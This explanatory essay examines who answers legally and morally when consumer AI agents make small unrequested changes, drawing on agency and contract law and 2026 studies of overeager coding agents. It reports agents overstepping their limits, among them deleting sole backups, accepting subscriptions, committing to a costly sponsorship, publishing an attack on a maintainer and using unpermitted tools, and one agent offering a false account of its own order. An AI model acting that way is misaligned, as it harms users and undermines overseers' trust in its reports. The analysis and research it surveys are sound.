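# Who bears responsibility when consumer AI agents make small unrequested changes

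## What an unrequested change is and who could answer for it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools such as files, websites, email or payment accounts to carry out a task in several steps. People use consumer agents for personal tasks such as booking tables, tidying folders or reordering household supplies. Sometimes an agent finishes the task but also deletes files, accepts a subscription or moves an appointment without being asked. These are *unrequested changes*, meaning lasting effects of the agent's work that the user neither asked for nor would expect as part of the task.

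Press reports from 2026 describe several unrequested changes. The investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee, according to *EqualAI CEO* (Vogel, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of an AI governance group. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another investor gave his agent a photo of a shopping list and received 72 eggs that were not on it.

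It is hard to say who should bear even losses too small to hire a lawyer over, such as the price of a few cartons of eggs. The user handed over the login, one company trained the model, another may have built the product around it, and a shop or restaurant took the money. The US law firm FKKS says it is very uncertain how courts and regulators will treat such cases, because the acts of autonomous software do not fit neatly into any existing legal framework.

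### How one request becomes a chain of steps

As FKKS describes it, an agent interprets an open-ended instruction, plans how to reach the goal, and calls other tools to carry out the plan. Most agents combine a core model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, with tools and a memory of past interactions. The software around the model, called the *agent framework*, gives the model its tools, permissions and instructions. It works in a loop. The model outputs an action, and the framework executes it and returns the result, such as a web page or a list of files, to the model, which then outputs the next action.

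Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder printer ink. The agent might search old orders for the cartridge type, open the shop's site, sign in with a stored password, fill the basket, pick a delivery date, click through checkout, pay, and send the user a one-line report. The user specified the ink and left nearly everything else to the agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes that discretion as unavoidable, because people delegate in short, vague sentences that do not define how to do the job.

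An *approval prompt*, a request by the agent for the user's consent before it acts, can interrupt the chain at any link. Whether it does depends on how someone has set up the product. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents, concludes that the same model on the same task can fail differently under different settings, because what a person can see, stop or undo depends on how much the agent does between one point of user involvement and the next. Speed makes oversight harder. *The Future of Agentic AI* (DRCF, 2026), a paper by a forum of four UK regulators, gives the example of an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost simultaneously, which a user may find hard to follow.

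Consumer agents gained reach quickly during 2026. In March, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) wrote in *Agentic AI and consumers* that most consumer-facing products were still narrow and cautious, and that early shopping agents took simple actions after the user confirmed them. Vogel reports that by October, major financial institutions were finding personal agents operating in their customers' online accounts.

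### Three invented cases

The three cases below and their figures are invented. In each, nobody attacks the agent, and it completes the task but also does something the request did not mention.

| Case | The user's request | What the agent also does | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo case | Sort the holiday pictures | Deletes "duplicates", 140 of which were the only copies | €380 for data recovery |
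| Subscription case | Reorder ink for $38 | Accepts a membership at $9.99 a month | $39.96, because the user notices after four months |
| Calendar case | Find a free hour | Moves a dental appointment | €60 late fee |

In the photo case every deletion is an unrequested change, including the deletion of true duplicates, which harms nobody. The loss comes only from the 140. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar laboratory scenario. Coding agents, which write and run software, received a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, and one was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of a set of passwords and keys. A cautious agent would remove the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four products the paper illustrates destroyed the backup, but they appeared to have done the job because they also removed the rubbish.

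The membership in the subscription case ends up costing $1.96 more than the ink. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes a similar real case, though it is a post on a programmers' community blog and so thin evidence. A technology executive asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for Amazon cloud services he hadn't requested, and he was not sure what else it had touched. In the calendar case, as with Yeh's dinner reservation, a request to look something up ended in a booking. An agent can find a free hour by reading a calendar, without altering it.

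### Overreach and its neighbours

Every request has a *scope*, the set of actions it authorises, expressly or by reasonable implication. *Overreach* is an agent's going beyond that scope when nobody has attacked or tricked it. Qu and colleagues call this "overeager" behaviour and define it formally. In slightly simplified notation, an action *op* is overeager when

*op* ∉ *A* and (*W*(*op*) ≠ ∅ or *R*(*op*) ∩ *S* ≠ ∅).

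Here *A* is the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. *W*(*op*) is whatever the action changes, such as files or network connections. *R*(*op*) is what it reads, and *S* is a predefined list of sensitive locations, such as stored keys. An action therefore counts if it is outside the authorised set and either changes something or reads something sensitive. The consumer study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's goals. Some of these were acts, such as phoning an airport when the task did not include a call, and others involved data, such as reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. Such reading can be a serious intrusion, but it is overreach without an unrequested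 change because it leaves nothing to undo.

In a real dispute, the difficulty is establishing *A*, the authorised set. Researchers can write it down before they run each test, but a user and a company argue about it afterwards, with only the user's one-sentence instruction to go on.

Overreach is different from plain failure at the task, though people often confuse them. An agent that files the pictures from Crete under Corfu has sorted them badly but stayed within its scope. Mittal and colleagues, who catalogued 23 kinds of delegation failure from Reddit posts, counted cases where an agent exceeded the request and left out those where it merely could not solve the problem. Some cases are hard to classify. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* concerns a professor who also lost a year of lecture notes. The agent botched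 the job if it lost that material while rewriting it with new page numbers, but it overreached if it deleted files that it had no reason to touch for the renumbering.

*Prompt injection* is a separate problem, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email and the model treats them as if they came from the user. If someone had hidden a line in the ink shop's page telling agents to accept the membership, there would be an attacker to pursue and a security failure to explain. An ordinary membership offer is not an attack, however prominent it is, and an agent that accepts one without being asked has overreached.

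An agent may also have followed a badly worded request exactly. If the user in the photo case had written "sort these and get rid of the duplicates", deletion would have been within scope, and the dispute would be about the agent's competence in treating 140 unique pictures as duplicates. A single verb can change what the agent is allowed to do. An agent told to "make me a free hour on Thursday" arguably has permission to move the dentist appointment, which it would not have if the user had written "find" instead of "make".

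These categories depend on causes, which can be hard to establish. When the buyer of the 72 eggs demanded an explanation, the agent's reply suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in the photograph, which would have made the order a failure at the task. He pointed out that the list had no line for eggs, and the agent withdrew the explanation in its next reply. A model generates such explanations in response to a request for a reason, and they are poor evidence of what happened. A claimant also needs the log of the agent's actions.

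### Who stands behind the agent

The *model developer* trains the AI model and supplies it to others or uses it in its own product. The *product builder* turns a model into the agent that a consumer uses, which includes choosing its tools, its permissions and when an approval prompt appears. The *user* writes the request and gives the agent access to files and accounts. There are also outside parties, such as the shop, the bank, the website and the dental practice.

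One company may fill two of these roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and also sells a consumer agent built on them. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* promises users that "You keep the final say." Amazon offers Alexa for Shopping, which can buy items with the user's permission, making Amazon both product builder and seller in the same transaction. When roles coincide, the user has fewer companies to choose between and can contact one without first finding out whether the model or the framework was at fault.

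An agent's unrequested change can leave outside parties better or worse off. The shop in the subscription case gains $39.96, while the dental practice collects €60 but may have an empty chair to set against it. An identity-verification executive quoted in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* says that banks treat an agent's purchase as the responsibility of the customer who authorised the agent. JPMorgan went further and began blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Businesses also use agents, and the CMA tells UK firms in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. That guidance covers a firm's own agent dealing with customers, so it leaves open who is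 responsible when a customer's agent makes a mistake in the firm's shop.

The agent is not on this list because it has no money and no legal standing. After the syllabus was lost, the software's message to the professor read in part, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". That confession is worthless to him because it doesn't identify anyone who could pay. Vogel notes that California now prevents companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

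### Three senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" may mean who has a legal duty to pay for the loss. FKKS lists several ways to decide this: agency law, based on what the user authorised or later accepted; product liability, which can apply to the developer, the deploying company or an intermediary; the contracts between the parties; and statutes that assign responsibility directly. A duty to pay need not involve wrongdoing. Under *strict liability*, a company owes compensation for harm caused by a defective product without proof that anyone was careless.

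The question may instead be who had a duty to design the product to prevent the change. The amount of the loss then matters less than who could easily have prevented it. In its example of a personal shopping and finance agent, the CMA suggests mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, strong logs, and clear accountability, including liability, if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. Companies do not always settle these matters in advance. When EqualAI took senior executives through a simulated crisis at a fictional firm, according to Vogel, the supplier contracts did not specify who was responsible for an agent's error, and people had assumed that someone was in charge of oversight but had not assigned the job to anyone.

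Moral blame, a third kind of responsibility, falls on people who knew or should have known of a risk and could have acted otherwise. They might include an engineer who shipped a delete tool with no way to restore files, or a manager who read the complaints and ignored them. A user who kept no backup of the holiday pictures may deserve a little blame for the size of the loss, but none for the deletion.

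The three do not always occur together in practice. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said that Instinct had sent an email on her behalf without consulting her, and described the email as innocuous. She had no loss to be compensated for, but the design that let the email go out unreviewed was as open to criticism as if she had lost a job over it. Conversely, a strictly liable company may owe full compensation even though its engineers did everything one could fairly ask of them.

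### Why small losses are a problem of their own

Pursuing a small claim often costs more than the claim is worth. Suppose recovering the $39.96 takes three hours of forms, messages and waiting. A user who values their time at more than $13.32 an hour would lose by trying, even if success were certain. With an even chance of success, the threshold drops to $6.66. The larger €380 claim in the photo case may not be worth pursuing either if the company denies that its software was at fault. An expert would then have to work out from the logs whether the model, the framework or the user's own settings led to the deletion, and could easily charge more than €380.

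Many users will never make that calculation because they won't notice the change. A $9.99 charge looks like any other line on a card statement, and a missing photograph may go unnoticed until someone looks for it. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to judge a range of failures, and the users thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. These are opinions about scenarios, not measured detection rates, but actual incidents provide some support. The security firm Manifold keeps a public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, and Vogel reports that the median one took 70 days to come to light. A security firm's list probably leans towards breaches at companies, so it is only a rough guide to what goes unnoticed in a household.

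Another reason public records are likely to understate small losses is that the two repositories from which Wang and colleagues drew their 695 incidents collect publicly reported cases. The case of the 72 eggs made the news because people found it funny, but a €60 dental fee does not.

If the agents of 100,000 customers accept the same $9.99 monthly membership and each customer takes four months to notice, the shop collects just under $4 million, but no customer has lost enough to justify a dispute. The companies that could prevent the error receive few complaints, so they have little reason to spend money on preventing it. Small charges are, however, cheap to refund for a company that wants to keep its customers. American Express, the only card provider that Kiplinger found offering protection against mistaken purchases by agents, has evidently decided that it can afford the refunds, though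 customers still have to spot a charge before they can ask for their money back.

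## Deciding whether the change was authorised

If the user authorised a change, the agent did not overreach, even if the user later regrets the change. Authorisation therefore comes before any question about defects or carelessness. An assessor should look first at the request, then at the permissions the user had already given, then at anything the user approved afterwards. Often these don't settle the question, and the answer depends on what a reasonable user would expect the task to include.

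### Reading what the user asked for and allowed

Whether a change was authorised depends mostly on the user's request as it stood when the agent acted. "Find a free hour" calls for reading a calendar, and "reorder ink for $38" specifies a product and a price. "Sort the holiday pictures" is less specific because it leaves open what to do with duplicates.

Standing permissions are settings, saved instructions and access rights that outlast a single task. Some record what the user wants, such as a spending cap or a saved note to keep the photo library free of duplicates. Others only give access. An agent that sorts pictures needs permission to change the folder, and the same permission often allows deletion. Access to a folder is therefore weak evidence that the user wanted anything in it deleted.

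The level of autonomy the user chose is better evidence. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes a range from agents that fill a basket and wait for a "yes" to agents that compare, book, pay and forward the invoice by themselves. A user who chooses an agent at the more autonomous end has left more to the software, although Rida argues that wider autonomy calls for tighter budgets and lists of approved services. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says that a user who has repeatedly let an agent do a type of task without intervening may also have authorised that type of task by implication. That inference makes sense only if the user knew about the earlier tasks.

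Users can give permission only on their own behalf. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, Comet had logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their direction, and the court reasoned that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's.

A user can also make a change their own by approving it afterwards. Lawyers call this *ratification*, and it requires the user to knowingly accept the benefits of the act. In the subscription case, four months of unread card statements do not amount to knowledge. A user who noticed the charge in the second month and kept using the membership's discounts would be in a much weaker position to dispute it. Clicking an approval prompt before the act is also evidence of authority, but its weight depends on what the user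 could see and understand at the time.

If none of this settles the question, it helps to ask whether the user could have undone the change. People who delegate a task tolerate a lot of guesswork about steps they can reverse, but a sensible assistant would check before taking a step they can't. If the agent in the photo case had moved the suspected duplicates into a separate folder, few users would have objected. But reversibility is only a clue, since a user who tells an agent to delete files has authorised a permanent change.

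Disclosure is another clue. If the agent announces a step and the user lets it go ahead, the user's silence is some evidence of consent. Reporting a change afterwards can't authorise it, but it gives the user a chance to object while the change is still easy to undo, provided the report describes the change and doesn't just say "ink ordered".

Small changes can also add up. Moving one flexible reminder may be a fair part of planning someone's week, but moving eleven appointments with six different people is not, even if no single move would have bothered anybody. It therefore helps to judge the whole series of changes as well as each one.

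### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Courts have long asked the same questions about human agents, such as brokers and estate agents, who act on behalf of someone else, the *principal*. American courts draw heavily on the American Law Institute's scholarly summary of the case law, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). An agent has *actual authority* to do something when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done.

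Actual authority can be express or implied. Implied authority covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law textbook, gives the example of an agent who must drive a package across the country. The agent may buy petrol at the principal's expense but not sell a house.

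An expensive choice can still be authorised. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant who learns at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over others that charge $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority, because the matter was urgent, the courier was a common choice and the boss gave no instructions about cost. A principal who gives an agent a lot of discretion may regret it but must accept the reasonable results.

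Authority to make a deal is less likely to cover extras bundled into it. In another Open Casebook example, an agent with authority to buy books may sign the purchase agreement, but not one containing a clause that sends the buyer's unrelated legal claims to private arbitration. The book cites a case in which a court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement inside a client's hospital admission form. Accepting a membership offered during an ink order looks much like agreeing to such a clause.

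Under *apparent authority*, a principal may have to honour an act they never authorised if an outsider reasonably believed the agent had authority and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that private limits on an agent do not count against an outsider when they contradict what the principal told that outsider, or when the agent followed customary practice in the trade. The shop saw a signed-in customer with a stored card, but not the user's private instruction to buy only ink.

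The shop may not have known that software was doing the clicking. Under the American Law Institute's rule, a principal hidden in this way can't rely on private instructions that cut the agent's authority below what an outsider would reasonably have assumed. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (2001) defends this strictness on economic grounds, arguing that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. That is often the principal when the agent is human, since the principal chose and instructed the agent, but for a consumer AI agent it may well be the product builder, who has no place in the traditional trio of principal, agent and outsider.

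### Why software is not a legal agent

An AI agent can't be an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. Software is not a person and can't agree to anything. The Institute classes computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them in its commentary on section 1.04, which defines a person.

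The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model US statute from 1999, rests on the reasoning that people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use, since a tool has no will of its own. Taken literally, this would be harsh on users, because the user in the photo case would count as having deleted their own pictures. But the Act's drafters also foresaw software that acts "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts room to treat it differently.

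Agency law is attractive because it sets a limit that the tool view lacks, the scope of what the principal asked for. Desai and Riedl oppose applying it directly because it disciplines agents through lawsuits and lost pay, which cannot deter software. They instead use it as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Kolt (2026) also uses it to identify problems, including discretion and loyalty, and doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly.

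Courts have nonetheless drawn on agency law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California federal court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, the company that supplied AI tools for screening job applicants, was itself an agent of the employers using them. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, think a company that runs a shopping assistant could likewise be treated as its customers' agent. It would then owe them a duty of loyalty and a duty to stay within its actual authority, and a user could base a claim for overreach directly on the second duty. A disclaimer might not protect the company because, as DeMott explains, courts look at how a relationship works and not just at its label. But Frankfurt Kurnit regards how this applies to consumers as unsettled, and *Mobley* concerned a supplier to businesses.

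### Yao's three types of interaction

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, offers a more detailed way to use these ideas in tort, the law of compensation for wrongs outside contract. Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together, in which people intend a joint activity, fit their plans to each other's, respond to each other, stay committed and know all this about one another. Yao does not believe that software meets these conditions, but uses them to locate where an interaction broke down and to distinguish three types of interaction: pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift. Collaborative planning can run in either direction, so it has two rows below.

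| Interaction | Who plans what | Matching law | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The user controls every step | Product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Collaborative planning, with the agent following the user | The user sets the goal and the agent selects the means | The control test for independent contractors | Often the developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
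| Collaborative planning, with the user following the agent | The agent recommends and the user carries it out | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | Depends on whether the user had the information to check the advice |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim the user never endorsed | "Frolic and detour", then strict product liability | The developer |

Under the control test, someone who dictates how a worker does a job is an employer and is liable for the worker's wrongs, while someone who orders only a result has hired a contractor and generally is not liable. Yao compares a user who types "arrange a speaking slot" to a contractor's customer, and the developer to a firm that gave the contractor dangerous tools without restrictions.

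"Frolic and detour" comes from cases about employees who stray from their work. A delivery driver who stops for coffee is on a detour, and the employer is still liable for a crash, but if the driver takes the van to another city to visit a friend, that is a frolic and the employer is not liable. Yao argues that an agent that drifts to an aim of its own is on a "computational frolic", so the user is not liable and the developer is liable for a defective design.

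The main evidence is the *interaction log*, a timestamped record of the user's inputs, the agent's outputs and tool calls, and any approvals. For the particular step that did the harm, Yao would have a court ask:

- Did the user set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, in ordinary means-and-ends terms?
- Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions granted?
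- Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, by being irreversible, affecting third parties, having legal consequences or reaching outside the user's ordinary environment?

A harmful step is classed as collaborative planning if it was connected to the goal but unauthorised, and as drift if it was not connected to the goal. An agent must ask for confirmation before crossing a high-risk boundary, but crossing one does not by itself determine how the step is classed.

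One incident can contain both types. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had told it to fix bugs and blog about the work, which Yao classes as collaborative planning. The agent moved towards drift when it wrote the attack. It then published the attack without review, which raised the question of why its design allowed that.

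The frolic comparison is the weakest part of the scheme. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an employee leaves the scope of employment by following an independent course not meant to serve the employer at all. Software has no purposes of its own, so Yao has to substitute a missing link in the log for the employee's motive. The doctrine also protects employers from claims by strangers, whereas in the photo and subscription cases the user is the victim. Showing that the user isn't liable doesn't get the user's money back, and the claim against the developer has to rest on product liability.

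One problem with the log is that the company keeping it is often the likely defendant. Yao argues that courts should therefore hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled them. Yao acknowledges that the framework is a proposal for how courts should allocate liability, and that nobody has yet tested it against their decisions.

### The Davos sponsorship

Yao tests the framework on an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it contacted people connected to the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). When Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

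Sponsorship was a means of getting into Davos, so the log would probably connect it to the goal. Yao does not call this drift, and the control test applies. Heyneman chose the goal, and the agent chose the contacts, the negotiating position and the terms. In Yao's view, a general request for access should not authorise a five-figure commitment. The developer or deployer may therefore be liable if the product could agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step, which Yao's proposed design standard would require. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts.

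A broad request can be read as authorising the change or not. Someone who asks for a way into an expensive event has arguably accepted that it may cost money, and the agent needed freedom to negotiate if it was to succeed. Yao concedes that the language of authorisation "can then point both ways". Without deciding what "arrange" means, a court can still check the log to see whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the user shared or something the agent chose without ever putting it to him.

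This reply works well for 24,000 francs but less well for small sums. Agents make dozens of choices about how to do a task without asking the user, such as the delivery date for the ink, and nobody thinks those are all unauthorised. The high-risk boundary doesn't separate the serious choices from the trivial ones, because buying the ink has legal consequences just as signing up for the membership does. For small changes, the log can show that the agent didn't ask, but somebody still has to judge whether a reasonable user would have wanted it to.

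### When the agent's contract binds the user

A deal that a user never wanted may still bind them to a third party. Whether the bank must treat the resulting payment as unauthorised is a separate question. In the US, the starting point for deciding whether the user is bound is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

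Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The ink shop's checkout software and the user's AI agent are both electronic agents. The drafters explained that the intention a contract needs comes from the way people program and use the machines. The user therefore can't escape the membership just by showing that no human agreed to it. The section rules out only that argument, and the ordinary law of contract and mistake still applies.

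Section 10 includes a right to undo some errors. West Virginia's version, *Effect of change or error*, covers "an error made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent. The standard example would be a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that has no confirmation page. To undo the error, the shopper must report it promptly on discovering it and take reasonable steps to return the goods, and must not have used or benefited from them. A contract can't remove this right.

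Stern and Greenwood read this more generously and believe customers can reverse a purchase when their own shopping agent made the mistake and its provider gave them no way to prevent or correct it. The text doesn't support that reading. The drafters' comment limits the right to errors made by individuals and leaves an electronic agent's errors to the general law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught them. Even if the AI agent belongs to the product builder, so that the user was dealing with "another person's" agent, the error would still have to be the user's, and the user in the subscription case asked for the right thing.

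That leaves the doctrine of *unilateral mistake*, under which one party's mistake can undo a contract. According to Stern and Greenwood, the mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and materially harm the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable, meaning extremely unfair. In their example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel might have had reason to know of the mistake if the booking mentioned the Texas conference.

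The ink shop received no such note. A court might also decide that anyone who lets an agent shop bears the risk of its errors. And $9.99 a month is hardly unconscionable. The user would have a better chance with evidence that the shop knew agents were accepting its offer by accident, for instance because their owners kept cancelling.

European law is more favourable to the user by default. Rida explains that under most European civil codes, a representative's act generally binds the principal only within the powers granted, though apparent authority is an exception there too. The EU's digital identity wallet could reduce uncertainty about what an agent is authorised to do. It can carry a certificate stating, for example, that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person, which a shop could check before accepting an order. The rollout was still under way when Rida wrote in December 2025.

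### Applying the test to the three cases

In the calendar case, moving the appointment was unauthorised whether or not the week was full. It went beyond finding a free hour, affected a third party and led to a fee. If the week was full, the log might show that the agent moved the appointment to create a gap, which would make the move an unauthorised means in Yao's scheme. If there was already a free hour, the move served none of the user's purposes and looks like drift. The dental practice may still be entitled to its €60 if the message came from the patient's own account, because the practice had no reason to doubt the message.

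The membership in the subscription case is also outside the request, which named one product and one price. If the shop sold ink at $38 only to members, joining might be incidental to the order, although a monthly charge with no end date would still be a lot to infer from a request for ink. Between the user and the product builder, the change was unauthorised. The shop can reasonably argue that the membership binds the user anyway, because the order came through the user's own account.

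The photo case is the most borderline. Many people would regard deleting duplicates as part of sorting, and the deletions affect no one but the user. A saved instruction to keep the library tidy, or earlier clear-outs that the user had seen and accepted, could be enough to authorise them. Without either, permanent deletion goes further than sorting requires, because the agent could have set the suspected duplicates aside without harming anyone. If a court held that sorting included removing duplicates, the loss of the 140 unique pictures would be a failure in carrying out the task rather than overreach.

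## Tracing the change to the model, the product or the instruction

Once a change turns out to be unauthorised, an assessor needs to know what produced it. The AI model output the action, the agent framework carried it out, and the user's request may not have ruled it out. Most unrequested changes have more than one cause. For example, a model that tends to delete photographs can do so only if the product gives it a delete tool. Several research groups measured these influences in 2026, mostly on coding agents, and reached different conclusions about which matters most.

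### How training can teach a model to overreach

Developers train models for this kind of work largely through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends on the finished result. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, explain why such a score can fail to discourage overreach. A common method compares each attempt's score with the average score for a group of attempts at the same task. The difference, known as the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt.

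Suppose an agent attempts the ink order four times and buys the right cartridge each time, but once also accepts the membership. The scores below are invented and simplify the method. They compare the results with and without a penalty of 0.5 for accepting the membership.

| Attempt | Score for the result | Advantage | Score with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three that only buy ink | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.125 |
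| The one that also joins | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.375 |

If only the result counts, all four attempts get the same score, so training does nothing to discourage the membership. The penalty lowers the score of attempts that include the membership, so training can discourage it.

Li and Shi tested this with small models on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. Models rewarded only for results learned to solve the tasks but broke side rules in nearly every run, for instance by repeating a request that someone had just refused. Penalising these breaches brought them close to zero without reducing success. In a harder test with real computer commands, the penalty cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per run, though the models solved few tasks with or without it. Using the penalty without any reward for results failed completely, because the models could most safely avoid it by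 doing nothing.

Training can also reward overreach directly. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that a model could complete within the rules but could score higher on by breaking them. If *V* is the score, then in these tasks

best *V* within the rules < best *V* outside the rules.

In one task, the model could get more work done by calling an outside service more often than its instructions allowed. Only a quarter of the training tasks contained this kind of conflict, yet by the end of training the small model broke the rules for a higher score in 97.9% of attempts at that task. The instructions had stated the limits throughout, so clear wording does not always protect a user. In theory, a fixed penalty for any breach makes compliance the better strategy if the penalty is larger than the score gained by breaking the rules. But Shen found that such a penalty only partly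 corrected models that had already learned to break them.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) describes a similar effect in a simulated shop. The usual training score checks the category, features, options and price of the item the agent buys. The researchers added two tools that the agents had no permission to use, and the agents began using them as they trained for a higher score. Such a score would rate the ink order as perfect even if the agent had also signed up for the membership.

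These experiments show that the mechanism exists, but they can't show that it shaped any particular consumer product. Developers' own reports link it more closely to real products. Lim and Neo (2026) quote three of them in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported "excessive proactiveness" in its model Kimi K3 and named training on long tasks as the suspected cause. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests and known faults, mentions rare attempts to get round restrictions to do something the user had asked for. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes "went beyond the user's authorization to keep a task running".

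Companies have little reason to exaggerate such faults, so their admissions are good evidence that the tendency is real. But Anthropic and OpenAI found their cases by monitoring internal use, so these cases are a poor guide to how often households would encounter one.

### What the agent framework lets through

The model's proposed action takes effect only if the framework allows it. The framework also adds its own instructions, which users seldom see.

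Qu and colleagues built a test, Overeager-Gen, to compare products. It has 500 scenarios, each with an ordinary request, a set of files and some traps, such as a backup that a careful agent would leave alone. The researchers accepted a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent triggered fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. They carried out about 7,500 runs with six models in four coding products: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open platform OpenHands. They used fixed rules to score each run from its log and from copies of the files before and after.

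The same model overreached at very different rates in different products. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Across the three models that ran in every product, overreach rates were between 0.2% and 4.5% in OpenHands and between 5.4% and 27.7% in the other products. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, so it did not avoid overreach by doing less.

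These rates are for agents running without the separate permission checks that some products offer, and they probably include some changes that users would have accepted. People reviewed 50 of the runs and agreed with the rules on 19 of the 25 runs marked as overreach.

### What the request leaves unsaid

Overeager-Gen also tested the effect of stating limits. For 76 hand-picked scenarios, Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the request that were identical except for a passage saying what the user consented to. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

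| Model in Claude Code | Overreach with the limits stated | Overreach with the passage removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Since nothing else changed, the missing passage must account for most of the increase. But the size of the effect depends a lot on which scenarios are tested. In the full set of 500, the researchers varied the wording, files, distractions and traps along with the stated limits. The gap for GLM-4.6 between requests with no stated limits and those with explicit ones then shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6, which is too small to tell apart from chance. The 17.1-point gap shows how much a sentence can matter in a sensitive case, but it isn't an estimate of the protection an average user would get from writing one.

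It also doesn't show that users who leave the sentence out are at fault. Short, vague requests are normal, and a product builder can expect them.

### Why the coding studies disagree

A second test, by an overlapping group of researchers, produced very different results for OpenHands. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined the same four frameworks with five models and ran each of the 20 pairs 500 times. Agents overreached in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, with rates ranging from 4.80% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

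| Framework | Overeager-Gen, average of three models | SNARE, average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17.4% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 8.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 1.9% | 36.2% |

OpenHands was the safest framework in Overeager-Gen but the worst in SNARE. Some of the models differ, but that can't explain much, because Sonnet 4.6 appears in both studies and its rate in OpenHands rose from 1.1% in Overeager-Gen to 42.8% in SNARE. The scoring is a more likely reason. Overeager-Gen counted only the traps its designers had set, whereas SNARE also counted any run that unexpectedly added or removed a file. SNARE's wider rule catches damage that nobody anticipated, but it also catches harmless working files left behind, which many users would accept. The low OpenHands rates in Overeager-Gen are therefore weaker evidence for asking first than they seemed.

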